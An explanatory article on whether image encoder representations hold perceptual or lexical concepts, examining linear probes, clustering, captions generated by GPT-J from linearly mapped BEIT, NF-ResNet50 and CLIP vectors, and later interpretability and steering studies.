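# Testing whether model representations encode perceptual or lexical concepts: probes, clusters and generated text

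## Perceptual concepts, lexical concepts and the three tests

An image encoder is a neural network that turns each picture into a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call a representation or an embedding. Any later program that works from the vector, such as one that sorts or captions photographs, has only those numbers to use. Researchers therefore want to know what information the numbers contain, and much of their work contrasts how a thing looks with what people call it. They study the same question in language models, which compute their vectors from text.

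Suppose the vector for a photograph of a squirrel on a branch holds only perceptual information: small animal, brown fur, trees behind it. A program with that vector could match the photograph to other pictures of small furry animals in woods, distinguish it from pictures of whales, and tell whether the animal has fur. But it might well mistake the squirrel for a rabbit. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) use the same two animals to describe the captions they were looking for, which miss the squirrel but mention something similar and furry.

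Suppose the vector holds only the category "squirrel". The program could always name the animal and tell it from a rabbit. It could also group the photograph with one of a black squirrel on a lawn and with a child's drawing of a squirrel, even though they share few colours or textures with it. It could not report this squirrel's colour or where it sat, because those facts vary from one squirrel to the next.

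Real vectors mix perceptual and lexical information, and the two are hard to separate even in principle. Squirrels look different from rabbits, so someone who has learned elsewhere which looks go with which word can work out the name from a detailed enough record of the ears and tail. A correct name therefore doesn't prove that the encoder groups its inputs by name. Anyone who knows that the animal is a squirrel can also guess that it has fur, so a correct answer about fur doesn't prove that the vector contains a record of fur.

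A **perceptual concept** groups things by sensed properties such as shape, colour, texture or surroundings. A **lexical concept** groups things by the word that a language uses for them. "Furry" is a perceptual concept, even though English has a word for it, because we can tell whether a thing is furry by looking at it. "Squirrel" is a lexical concept because deciding whether a thing is a squirrel requires knowing which animals English speakers call squirrels. Some properties fit neither definition well. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) tests attributes including "is green", "is eaten" and "grows on trees", but a photograph of an apple in a bowl shows only the first of these.

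### Coarse and fine

A concept can be broad (coarse-grained) or narrow (fine-grained), whether looks or words define it.

| | Perceptual | Lexical |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse** | furry; surrounded by water | "animal" |
| **Fine** | the exact pattern of one animal's fur | "squirrel"; narrower still, "red squirrel" |

Studies often compare only the top left cell with the bottom right. Merullo and colleagues describe what their label-free encoder conveys as coarse-grained and perceptual, and what it fails to convey as fine-grained and lexical. That wording leaves two explanations open. The vectors may lack categories based on words, or they may lack fine detail of every kind, in which case they would blur two fur patterns just as they blur squirrel and rabbit. To choose between these, one would have to test the other two cells as well: whether the vectors separate two nearly identical coats,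 and whether they separate animals from vehicles. (Animals and vehicles also look different, so even that test is not clean.)

A test can vary the breadth of its categories while keeping every label lexical. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) grouped photographs of plants and animals by their vectors and compared the groups with biological names at seven levels, from kingdom to species. Agreement was high for the broad ranks and fell steeply towards species, both for encoders trained on category labels and for encoders trained without them. A poor result on narrow categories is therefore not, on its own, a sign that an encoder's training lacked words.

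### Three ways to train an image encoder

This research mainly compares encoders trained with different amounts of language. Merullo and colleagues call this amount **linguistic supervision**, and they chose three encoders that differ in it: BEIT (no language), NF-ResNet50 (category labels) and CLIP (full captions).

*BEIT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) divides each image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14-by-14 grid of patches. A second network, already trained to compress and reconstruct images, assigns each position in the grid one of 8,192 codes. Bao and colleagues call these codes "visual tokens", but they have nothing to do with words. Training then hides about 40 per cent of the patches, in blocks, and the encoder predicts their codes from the visible ones. *Teaching Matters* (2022) contrasts this with MAE, a related method that reconstructs the hidden pixels. Bao and colleagues avoided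 predicting pixels because it tends to waste a model's capacity on very local detail.

A model does better at this task if it has learned which visual features tend to occur together. For example, a bushy tail at the edge of a gap makes a small furry body likely, and the model doesn't need an animal's name to predict this. Bao and colleagues took their pictures from ImageNet and ignored the labels, but people had assembled that large collection category by category, so the choice of pictures may still slightly reflect the vocabulary.

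NF-ResNet50 learned to classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to each photograph's correct category. The network receives that category as an arbitrary number, never as text. But two look-alike animals with different names have different numbers, so training pushes their vectors apart however similar the photographs are.

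In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which were trained together. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and scores all N × N combinations of image and text by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Training raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers those of the other N² − N. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step scores over a billion combinations. Radford and colleagues argue that a fixed list of categories limits what a model can learn, whereas a caption can mention anything. It may contain "squirrel", but also "grey" or "asleep on a fence", so captions supply words for appearances as well as the names of things.

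The ordering suggests the hypothesis that lexical concepts become clearer as linguistic supervision increases, while perceptual concepts are present throughout. All three kinds of training reward an encoder for recording some information about appearance. Classification also penalises it for giving the same vector to things that look alike but have different names, and caption matching does so when the captions use those names. Masked-image prediction has no such penalty. Merullo and colleagues proposed a version of this hypothesis after BEIT did badly on questions about images. They suggested that its vectors hold visual information that does not correspond well to lexical categories.

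Oneata and colleagues connect the idea to a dispute in cognitive science about the role of words in forming categories. They reason that if language shapes how people categorize the world, encoders trained with more language should better match the properties that English speakers attribute to things. They apply the same ordering to newer encoders. ViT-MAE and DINOv2 are trained without labels, Max ViT is trained on categories, and CLIP and SigLIP are trained on captions.

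BEIT, NF-ResNet50 and CLIP differ in architecture and amount of training data as well as in language, and either of those differences could produce a gap that looks like an effect of words. To remove them, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, a label-free method, with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. They then fitted linear classifiers to the vectors.

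| Labels | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower types | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that language supervision helps with fine-grained categories. Their results for cars and birds support this, but their results for flowers don't, so the rule holds loosely at best. They also searched for pairs of images that CLIP placed close together and DINO placed far apart, or the reverse. The pairs CLIP placed close together tended to share a type of object or some visible text, while those DINO placed close together tended to share colours and style, which is roughly what the hypothesis predicts.

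In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained label-free encoders of up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 2 billion web images, and CLIP encoders of the same sizes on the same images with their captions. At 5 billion parameters and above, the label-free encoders could beat CLIP on average at answering questions about images. In this test a language model first adapts to each encoder, so the results show what a trained model can extract from the vectors but little about how the vectors are arranged. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a weakness of BEIT as a permanent limit on learning from pictures alone. Label-free training also now uses datasets larger than ImageNet. *DINOv3*, which *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) cites as an example, used 1.7 billion images.

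### A probe, a clustering, a caption

All three tests start with the vectors that a trained encoder produces. The encoder is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during the tests.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those vectors. Its input is a set of vectors with labels of the researcher's choosing, which can be lexical ("squirrel", "rabbit") or perceptual ("striped", "plain"). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as

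softmax(Wx + b)

where x is the vector, W a table of weights with one row per label, and b one further number per label. The expression Wx + b gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For 50 animal names and a vector of 2,048 numbers, W has 102,400 weights. Training adjusts W and b on some of the images, and the output of interest is the accuracy on the rest. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, because they take a reading without affecting the model.

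A good reading means that a weighted sum of the numbers is enough to recover the label. This is a stronger claim than saying that the numbers contain the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the file's raw bytes contains more information than the visible picture, but only a person shown the picture would recognise the danger in time. Similarly, no layer of a network can add information about its input, but later layers can make that information easier to use. In ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet categories, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 99 per cent on the input pixels to 31 per cent at the last block they measured.

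A probe can therefore fail even when the representation encodes the label, because the label may be in a form the probe cannot extract. When a probe succeeds, part of its accuracy may come from what the probe itself has learned. Encoders like NF-ResNet50 also have an advantage when the labels are category names, since their original training already fitted a linear classifier to the last layer.

**Clustering** groups the vectors by closeness and uses no labels to do so. The input is the vectors and the output is a group number for each. A common method, k-means, works like this:

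1. Choose the number of groups, k, and k starting centres, for example k of the vectors picked at random.
2. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes group.

The procedure reduces the sum of squared distances between the vectors and their centres. It always stops, but different starting points can produce different groupings. The researcher looks at the labels only after the groups have formed. If the squirrels fill one group and the rabbits another, the distances between vectors reflect the animals' names, or at least something that goes with them. If both animals are instead grouped with everything else photographed in a wood, the vectors are close because the surroundings are similar.

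Lowe and colleagues found a case like the second in photographs of house numbers, where the groups matched the colour and font of the digits more closely than the digits' identity. They point out that images can often be grouped in several legitimate ways, while their labels record just one. If the groups match names poorly, then other differences account for more of the distance between vectors, and a probe might still find the name. To display the vectors, researchers often use UMAP. *UMAP* (2018) introduced this method, which draws the vectors as points on a plane and keeps near neighbours close together, with some distortion.

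The third kind of evidence is **generated text**, which the researcher gets by passing the representation to a language model and reading the output. The representation usually enters the model as a **soft prompt**. A language model normally begins by replacing each word, or piece of a word, with a vector from a fixed table. A soft prompt is a set of vectors placed directly in front of these embedded words, without going through the table. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) trains soft prompts by adjusting only the prompt vectors while the language model stays frozen. Such vectors need not correspond to any word. When Lester and colleagues looked for the nearest words, they mostly found the ones they had started the training from, and little else they could interpret. Researchers therefore learn little from reading the prompt directly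 and have to read the text the model generates from it.

To make a soft prompt from a picture, Merullo and colleagues train a single linear layer that converts an image encoder's vectors, and leave the encoder and the language model unchanged. The language model then generates a sentence from the converted representation. If a photograph of a squirrel produces a sentence that mentions a squirrel, the category probably survived the conversion. If the sentence mentions a rabbit instead, something about size, fur or woodland got through without the name. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require the researcher to draw up a list of labels in advance. But the sentence also depends on what the language model has learned about what tends to appear in a picture with a squirrel.

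## Captions written from image representations

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) presented Frozen, a system that connected an image encoder to a language model trained only on text. Training kept the language model's weights fixed and adjusted the image encoder so that its output, fed to the language model as a soft prompt, led to suitable captions. Captions from such a system reveal little about what an image encoder learns by itself, because the encoder was trained to produce vectors that suit a language model.

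Merullo and colleagues removed that part of the training and trained only the linear layer between the two models. If the captions name the animal in a photograph, the encoder must have recorded something that corresponds to the name before it was connected to the language model. The experiment dates from 2022 and its models are old, but later work has used its method and studied the same question.

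### One linear layer between two frozen models

The language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For each training image, the procedure has four steps:

1. The frozen encoder turns the photograph into one or more vectors, v₁ to vₖ. BEIT produces one for each of its 196 patches.
2. The linear layer converts each vector to the length of GPT-J's word vectors: zᵢ = Wvᵢ + b.
3. The converted vectors go in front of the embedded words of the image's caption. GPT-J then gives a probability to each word of the caption, based on the converted vectors and the words before it.
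4. Training changes W and b so that these probabilities rise. Nothing else changes.

*Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (2024) takes over this objective from Merullo and colleagues and combines it with a second one. For a caption of N words, s₁ to s_N, the quantity that training reduces is

−(1/N) Σₜ log p(sₜ | z₁, …, zₖ, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

If the caption is "a squirrel on a fence" and GPT-J gives "squirrel" a probability of 0.01 after "a", that word adds 4.6 to the sum, whereas a probability of 0.5 would add only 0.7. The layer can lower the sum by converting squirrel photographs into vectors that make "squirrel" a likely next word. It can do this only if the encoder's vectors for squirrels have something in common that its vectors for other animals lack.

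The captions came from CC3M, a collection of about three million web images with the text that accompanied them. They gave every encoder in the experiment, including BEIT, some help from language, but only through the linear layer W. For BEIT, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers each, W has about 4.2 million weights.

Ordinary soft prompting, which *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) defines formally, trains one prompt per task and uses it for every input. Here each photograph gets its own prompt. W and b are the same for every photograph, so any difference between two prompts comes from the encoder.

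Using only a linear layer matters because a larger network could learn to recognise animals from raw visual detail, and the captions would then show what that network had learned. A linear layer can rotate or stretch the space of vectors, or discard some of its directions, but it can't separate squirrels from rabbits if no weighted sum of the encoder's numbers does. GPT-J applies many non-linear steps to its input, but it learned those steps from text.

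In an earlier abstract, Merullo and colleagues tested the hypothesis that text models and vision models learn "functionally equivalent" representations, up to a linear transformation. In the final version, they ask only whether the representations are similar enough for a linear map to work. The weaker wording fits the experiment better. A good caption shows that the linear layer carried over the information that captions use, but the two representation spaces could differ in every other respect.

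Linear maps also work well between vision models. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear layer could predict an image's representation in one model from its representation in another, even when the models were quite different. After aligning ordinary encoders with CLIP's space this way, they could classify images by comparing the aligned vectors with CLIP's vectors for category names. No language model generates text in that test, so it can help check whether an encoder's vectors support naming at all. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) uses linear layers to map images into a language model's space and text into a visual space, again with both models frozen.

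### Scores for captions and answers

Merullo and colleagues tested the captions on NoCaps, a set of human-captioned photographs chosen to include many objects that are rare in older captioning data. They compared BEIT, NF-ResNet50 and CLIP with untrained encoders that had random weights. They also included a second version of BEIT that was further trained to classify images.

| Encoder | Language in the encoder's training | NoCaps score (CIDEr-D) |
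|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoders | none | about 5 |
| BEIT | none | 18.9 |
| NF-ResNet50 | category labels | 28.5 |
| CLIP | captions | 43.9 |
| BEIT, fine-tuned to classify | category labels | 45.3 |

With untrained image encoders, the prompt contains almost no information about the picture, but GPT-J can still pick up the usual style of a caption and guess common words. Its captions scored about 14 points higher with BEIT, so GPT-J was getting information about the pictures from an encoder that had never trained on words. With CLIP, the single linear layer was competitive with systems such as MAGMA, which also adjust the image encoder and the language model.

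The first four rows follow the order that the hypothesis about linguistic supervision predicts. But CIDEr-D favours encoders that convey names. It counts the words and short phrases that a caption shares with the human captions for the same picture, and gives more weight to those that are rare across the whole set. "Squirrel" is rarer than "tree" or "brown". If people wrote "a squirrel on a branch", then "a small brown animal on a branch" is accurate but scores low, because it lacks the most heavily weighted word. BEIT's low score therefore shows that its captions use the wrong words or leave out the right ones, but not whether they describe the animal's appearance correctly.

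The fine-tuned BEIT provides the most informative comparison because, unlike NF-ResNet50 and CLIP, it has the same architecture as BEIT, divides the image into the same patches and supplies a prompt of the same length. Its extra training on category labels raised the score by 26.4 points, to slightly above CLIP's. So BEIT's poor result does not come from its architecture or from a general difficulty in connecting that kind of encoder to GPT-J. An encoder also doesn't need training on full captions to score highly, since category labels were enough.

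It is less certain that the words in those labels made the difference. Classification training also makes an encoder summarise the whole image, while BEIT's original task is to predict the content of individual patches. A control given equally long extra training on a whole-image task without words would help separate these two effects. The network also receives its categories only as numbers, so training on photographs sorted by fur pattern might improve the vectors for some captions too. The jump from 18.9 to 45.3 is strong evidence that training on named categories makes an encoder's output easier to caption, but weaker evidence that only this kind of training would do so.

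Comparisons between encoders in the table also need caution, because NF-ResNet50 and the fine-tuned BEIT differ by 16.8 points even though both learned from category labels. That difference is larger than the 15.4 points between NF-ResNet50 and CLIP, so CLIP's training on captions may not explain the latter gap.

Prompt length may be part of the reason. NF-ResNet50 supplied 2 vectors per image, CLIP 144 and BEIT 196. Merullo and colleagues say they could not control for this because it would have taken too much compute. They note that the work on Frozen found modest differences across a small range of lengths, but their own range is much wider. Prompt length could help explain why NF-ResNet50 did worse than CLIP, but it can't explain why BEIT did worse than NF-ResNet50 with nearly a hundred times as many vectors.

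BEIT did even worse at question answering. In the VQA benchmark, a system receives a photograph and a question about it, such as what colour a bus is. GPT-J had not been trained for this task, so Merullo and colleagues put examples before the question, each with an image, a question and an answer. With four examples, BEIT scored 31.72 per cent, while a "blind" version that received the questions without images scored 36.99 per cent. Blind guessing does this well because many questions have few likely answers, such as "yes" and "no".

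This result led Merullo and colleagues to suggest that BEIT's vectors fit lexical categories poorly. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though. If the vectors were merely uninformative, GPT-J could have ignored them and matched the blind score. It scored five points lower, so the vectors must have interfered with its answers. Four examples and a test question put 980 BEIT vectors into the prompt, among a few dozen words. The linear layer had learned to produce vectors that help caption one image at a time, and GPT-J had never processed a sequence with five blocks of them. A question about the colour of a bus also depends on perceptual information, which BEIT is supposed to convey well. The VQA score is therefore poor evidence about the kind of concept that BEIT's vectors contain.

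### Naming fifty animals

Merullo and colleagues used Animals with Attributes 2 to study what kind of mistake an encoder leads to, which neither benchmark shows. The dataset has about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and records which of 85 properties, such as "stripes", "claws" and "jungle", each kind has. GPT-J wrote a caption for each photograph, and the researchers checked which animals the captions mentioned.

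GPT-J's captions named the right animal for 13 per cent of the photographs with BEIT, 43 per cent with NF-ResNet50 and 59 per cent with CLIP. Although BEIT never saw a label, it gave GPT-J enough information to score well above the 2 per cent expected from picking one of the 50 names at random.

All three figures are probably too low. The researchers split each caption at its spaces and compared the pieces with the names, so a two-word name could never match. This is apparently why "polar bear" has a score of 0.00 for every encoder. Ten of the 50 names in the dataset have two words, including "blue whale", "giant panda" and "German shepherd". If all ten score zero for this reason and each animal counts equally, the highest possible result is 80 per cent. If the encoders did as well on those ten animals as on the rest, the corrected figures would be about 16, 54 and 74 per cent, in the same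 order but with wider gaps between them.

A caption can also be true without containing the dataset's name for the animal. The list includes collies, chihuahuas and dalmatians, and "a dog on the grass" describes any of them. Exact matching scores that caption the same as one that calls a collie a horse. The difference matters because the claim is that BEIT conveys coarse information but misses fine categories. Merullo and colleagues therefore measured how close the wrong animals were to the right ones, first by their place in WordNet and then by their properties.

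### How close the wrong animals are in WordNet

Wu-Palmer similarity scores how close two meanings are by their positions in WordNet's hierarchy, where a dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and so on up to "entity". As Pedersen, Patwardhan and Michelizzi explain in *WordNet::Similarity*, it takes the depth of the most specific ancestor that the two concepts share and scales it by the sum of their own depths. The formula, as it stands in SWI-Prolog's *WN_CONNECT source v1.3*, is

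similarity(a, b) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

where c is the shared ancestor. A concept compared with itself scores 1.

With "entity" as level 1, "dog" is at level 14, below physical entity, object, whole, living thing, organism, animal, chordate, vertebrate, mammal, placental, carnivore (level 12) and canine. "Cat" is also at level 14, below "feline". Their most specific shared ancestor is "carnivore", so their similarity is (2 × 12)/(14 + 14), or 0.857, which matches the value in NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*.

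The same counting gives scores for other pairs:

| Pair | Shared ancestor (level) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | carnivore (12) | 24/28 = 0.86 |
| Squirrel and rabbit | placental (11) | 22/27 = 0.81 |
| Squirrel and whale | placental (11) | 22/27 = 0.81 |
| Dog and cookbook | whole (4) | 8/21 = 0.38 |

The last pair comes from Packt's *Calculating WordNet synset similarity*, which also notes that the score is high for two such different things. The two middle rows are a bigger problem for a test of perceptual concepts. A squirrel looks far more like a rabbit than like a whale, but the measure gives both pairs the same score because all three animals belong to different branches of the placental mammals. An encoder that led GPT-J to write "rabbit" for every squirrel would therefore score the same as one that led it to write "whale".

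In *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, Wu and Palmer (1994) developed the measure for a different purpose, to help translate English verbs into Chinese, where a program has to choose the verb closest in meaning from many candidates. It compares word meanings using a hierarchy that lexicographers built. Using it to show that an encoder conveys perceptual information therefore means judging visual similarity by similarity in word meaning.

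When the captions named the wrong animal, its average similarity to the right one was about the same for all three encoders, at 0.80 for BEIT. Merullo and colleagues take this as support for the view that BEIT's mistakes are near misses. But distantly related animals can also score about this high, because all 50 animals are placental mammals and any two share an ancestor at level 11 or deeper in the tree. A rabbit and a whale, both at level 14 with no closer common ancestor, score 0.79, while a dog and a cat score only a little above 0.80.

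In the paper's appendix, the Wu-Palmer scores include a column headed "Random", which averages 0.76. Merullo and colleagues don't define this column, but it probably stands for randomly selected animals, because a column with the same heading does in the table of property scores, and 0.76 is roughly what random pairs of these mammals would give. If so, BEIT's mistakes score only 0.04 higher than random choices, which is a sixth of the possible improvement from 0.76 to 1. The Wu-Palmer result therefore gives little reason to think that the wrong animals resemble the right ones in looks or in kind.

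The equal averages also come from different photographs. CLIP's average excludes the 59 per cent of photographs it got right, leaving those that were hard for it, perhaps because the animal is small, half hidden or easily mistaken for a relative. BEIT's average covers nearly all the photographs, including many easy ones. A fair comparison would use only the photographs on which all three encoders led to a wrong name. The overall averages don't show whether BEIT would do better or worse than CLIP on those.

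Splitting the captions at spaces could distort this score as well. If a caption reads "a polar bear on the ice" and the program finds only "bear", the correct caption counts as a mistake with a very high similarity, because "bear" is directly above "polar bear" in WordNet. Encoders that recognise polar bears would therefore benefit most.

### How close they are in their properties

The second measure, which addresses the question more directly, scores how well the listed properties of the animals in the captions match those of the animal in the photograph. The score is average precision, which reaches 1 when every property the photographed animal has ranks above every property it lacks. If the photograph shows a leopard and the caption mentions a tiger, the claws, tail and diet of meat match, but the spots and stripes do not.

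BEIT's mean property score was 0.89, against 0.71 for randomly selected animals. This improvement of 0.18, out of a possible 0.29, is much larger than the one in the Wu-Palmer test and is the best evidence in the study for the perceptual reading. If BEIT's vectors encode looks and surroundings, GPT-J should name animals that share those features, whatever branch of WordNet they belong to, and the property score should rise more than the Wu-Palmer score, as it does. If the vectors grouped animals by biological kind, the wrong names should be close relatives of the right ones, and the Wu-Palmer score would rise well above chance, but it hardly rises.

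The comparison is flawed, however, because the Wu-Palmer average covers only mistakes, while the property scores also include captions that name the right animal. CLIP's score of 1.00 for tigers, for example, includes such captions. A correct name automatically gets full marks because an animal shares all its properties with itself, so BEIT's 0.89 partly reflects its correct names.

As a rough estimate, if the score is a plain average over captions and 13 per cent of them are correct, the wrong captions must average about 0.87 to bring the total to 0.89. That is still far above the 0.71 for random animals. But some captions mention no animal. If those don't count, the correct ones make up a larger share of the rest, and the average for the wrong ones falls. About 62 per cent of the scored captions would have to be correct for the wrong ones to score no better than random animals. That is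 unlikely for BEIT, so the wrong captions almost certainly account for some of the advantage over random animals.

The flaw matters more when comparing encoders. Suppose the wrong animals averaged 0.87 for both CLIP and BEIT. CLIP would still score about 0.95 overall and BEIT 0.89, because more of CLIP's captions are correct (59 per cent), even though neither encoder conveyed more about the animals it got wrong. Merullo and colleagues conclude that all three encoders transfer information about visual properties equally well. Testing that with this measure would require leaving out the correct captions and again using the same photographs for each encoder.

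The random-animal baseline also favors BEIT. Captions on the web mention dogs, horses and bears far more often than weasels or walruses, and GPT-J will tend to write the common names when BEIT's vector doesn't identify the animal. Many common animals are furry, brown and four-legged, as are most of the animals in the dataset. A model that wrote "dog" under every photograph might well beat a random choice from the 50 without receiving any information about the pictures. A stricter baseline would shuffle the captions that GPT-J wrote from BEIT's vectors among the photographs. This keeps the frequency of each name but removes the connection with the picture, so the difference between the real and the shuffled captions would have to come from BEIT.

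Several of the 85 properties aren't visible, including "smelly", "nocturnal", "hibernate", "smart", "timid", and whether an animal comes from the Old World or the New. A caption still gets credit for them because it is scored using a table of properties for the animal it names, and in that table a wolf and a fox share many habits as well as a similar build. One could repeat the analysis with only the colours, patterns and body parts. BEIT's advantage over the baseline should then grow if BEIT encodes what animals look like rather than what kind they are.

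Even if the lists contained only visible properties, they would describe the kind of animal and not the particular photograph. A horse's list includes "tail" even when the picture shows only its head. The score also depends on the animal names in the captions and ignores their descriptive words, even when it is used to show what BEIT conveys without names. If GPT-J writes "a furry animal with stripes" for a picture of a tiger, it has described two of the tiger's properties, but there is no animal name to look up. If it writes "zebra", the caption gets credit for the stripes without mentioning them.

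The same paper approaches the question without generated names, by training linear probes on the vectors and by drawing them with UMAP.

### Details that the language model adds

Merullo and colleagues also discuss what they call **LM (language model) runoff**. Suppose the prompt conveys that a photograph shows a beach. GPT-J writes "the beach", then "building a sandcastle", because "sandcastle" often follows "beach" in text. If the photograph does contain a sandcastle, the caption seems to show that the encoder recorded it, but GPT-J would have written the same words if the photograph had no sandcastle.

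A caption may include details that the language model guessed from other details rather than received from the image. The researchers regard this problem as very limited in scope and cite the blind model in the question-answering test as a control. They also argue that their results on several large datasets show that some image information gets through, though the exact amount is unknown. The untrained encoders support them, since captions generated without useful image information scored only about 5 points on NoCaps. But neither control covers guesses based on something the model correctly identified, such as a sandcastle added because the image shows a beach. One could measure this effect by comparing how often captions mention sandcastles for beach photographs with and without them.

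In the animal test, GPT-J's word associations could produce the pattern that counts as evidence for perceptual concepts. Suppose BEIT's vectors for a photograph of a seal in the sea convey only that the picture is mostly blue water with something dark in it. GPT-J has learned which animals appear in sentences about the sea, so it writes "a dolphin in the ocean". The name is wrong, but seals and dolphins both have flippers, swim, eat fish and live in the ocean, so the property score is high even though the vectors conveyed nothing about flippers. Surroundings are perceptual information too, so the broad conclusion might still hold, but the vectors would contain much less about the animal than the score of 0.89 suggests. Photographs of seals lying on grass would help show whether the vectors describe the animal or only its surroundings. If the captions still mention sea animals, the vectors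 must convey something about the seal's body.

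## Whose knowledge a generated description shows

A language model can add guessed details to a caption, so a word in the caption may correspond to nothing in the image representation. Even an animal's name could come partly from the language model, if the representation recorded only a small brown body and a bushy tail. The same problem arises when a language model describes another model's internal states.

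### Where an image becomes words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied where image content becomes language in the system that Merullo and colleagues had built by connecting BEIT to GPT-J with a linear layer. If the linear layer translates image content into language, the vectors it produces for an image of a squirrel should lie near GPT-J's own vectors for words such as "squirrel" or "fur".

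They tested this on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human captions. For each converted vector, they found the five nearest tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-J's table, and did the same for random vectors. They scored the results with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a text fits an image, and BERTScore, which compares a text with the human captions.

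| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | 0.329 |
| Tokens nearest to converted image vectors | 19.17 | 0.329 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | 0.525 |
| Nouns from human captions | 27.89 | 0.447 |

The converted vectors did no better than random ones. For a photograph of a snowboarder on a slope, the tokens nearest to one patch were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". GPT-J still captioned the picture "A person jumping on the ice", which gets the activity wrong but the scene nearly right, so the translation must happen inside GPT-J.

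To find out where, Schwettmann and colleagues examined the units in GPT-J's feedforward blocks. There are 16,384 of these in each of its 28 layers. An active unit adds a fixed vector to the model's running state, and passing that vector through GPT-J's output table shows which words the unit makes more likely. They scored each unit's contribution to the first noun of a caption as

g = Z × ∂y/∂Z

where Z is the unit's activity and y is the score that GPT-J gives the noun. A unit gets a high g if it is strongly active and the noun's score is sensitive to it. Most of the top units were in layers 5 to 10. Switching off the 6,400 highest-ranked units, about 1.4 per cent of the total, cut the probability of the noun by 80 per cent on average. Switching off 6,400 random units from the same layers hardly changed it.

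BEIT's vectors could contain lexical information even though their nearest tokens are gibberish, because the test only checks whether a vector sits next to the right word, and a vector can carry a category without doing so. Lester and colleagues had already found little they could interpret in the words nearest to soft prompts that worked well. Schwettmann and colleagues also studied only BEIT. CLIP's vectors lead GPT-J to the right animal far more often than BEIT's do, and if their nearest tokens are gibberish too, BEIT's lack of language training does not explain the gibberish.

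The units show how a language model can add things to a picture. The project page for *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* describes a unit in layer 12 that is most active on image regions containing water and promotes words including "swim", "water" and "fishes". It will also make "fishes" more likely for a lake with no visible fish. Merullo and colleagues called this kind of guess LM runoff, and here it is traced to a single unit. For another photograph, the units with the highest scores promoted words for kittens, birds, aircraft, boats and insects. It looks as though the image vectors were compatible with many nouns and GPT-J's later layers had to narrow them down.

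### Changing what the model describes

Schwettmann and colleagues intervened on GPT-J's units. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) instead altered the image representation itself and observed how the description changed. They used LLaVA-Next, in which a CLIP encoder feeds a 7-billion-parameter language model through a small two-layer network. Unlike GPT-J, this language model had further training on images.

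They first averaged the vectors at the image positions in each layer and trained linear probes to predict the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The probes performed about as well as classifiers trained directly on the output of label-free image encoders. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so they went on to **steering**, which has three steps:

1. Average the image vectors, at one layer, over photographs of a source category and over photographs of a target category.
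2. Subtract the source average from the target average.
3. Add the difference at every image position while the model describes a photograph of the source category.

Steering a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic, still outdoors. The description of a photograph of two lions changed to two people in lion costumes at medium strength and two people wearing backpacks at higher strength. The category changed while the setting or the number of figures stayed the same, so the model can represent category at least partly separately from these. The language model probably supplied the picnic, since the photograph contained none, the added vector came from pictures of pizza, and a picnic is a likely place to find a pizza in a field.

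Rajaram and colleagues then tried to steer the model with vectors derived from words. They used the output-table vectors for the two category names and, separately, the internal states produced when the model read the names as text. Neither worked better than random vectors. The model therefore holds lexical category information at the image positions that a probe can read and that affects its answers, but in a different form from the one it uses for the names.

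They also set the image vectors to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the descriptions' coherence, so they infer that the text positions already contain the necessary image information by then. Coherence is weak evidence for this, because a fluent description of the wrong object is still coherent. The steering results support the inference better, because the same change had less effect in deeper layers.

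### Models without a separate encoder

Some newer systems have no image encoder. They cut the picture into patches, apply a light linear conversion, and pass the result directly to a transformer that also processes the text. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained linear probes at every layer of several such models. The probes picked one of 31 concepts, such as "cow" or "siren", so random guessing would be correct about 3 per cent of the time.

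| Model without an encoder | Accuracy at the input | Best accuracy (layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.4% | 95.5% (21) |
| EVE | 23.5% | 92.6% (23) |
| Fuyu | 9.7% | 91.3% (32) |

In Qwen3-VL, which has a separate encoder, the accuracy was already 94.2 per cent at the input to the language model. Ogata and Nakashima conclude that the early layers of the other models perform the encoder's function, and call these layers a "virtual encoder".

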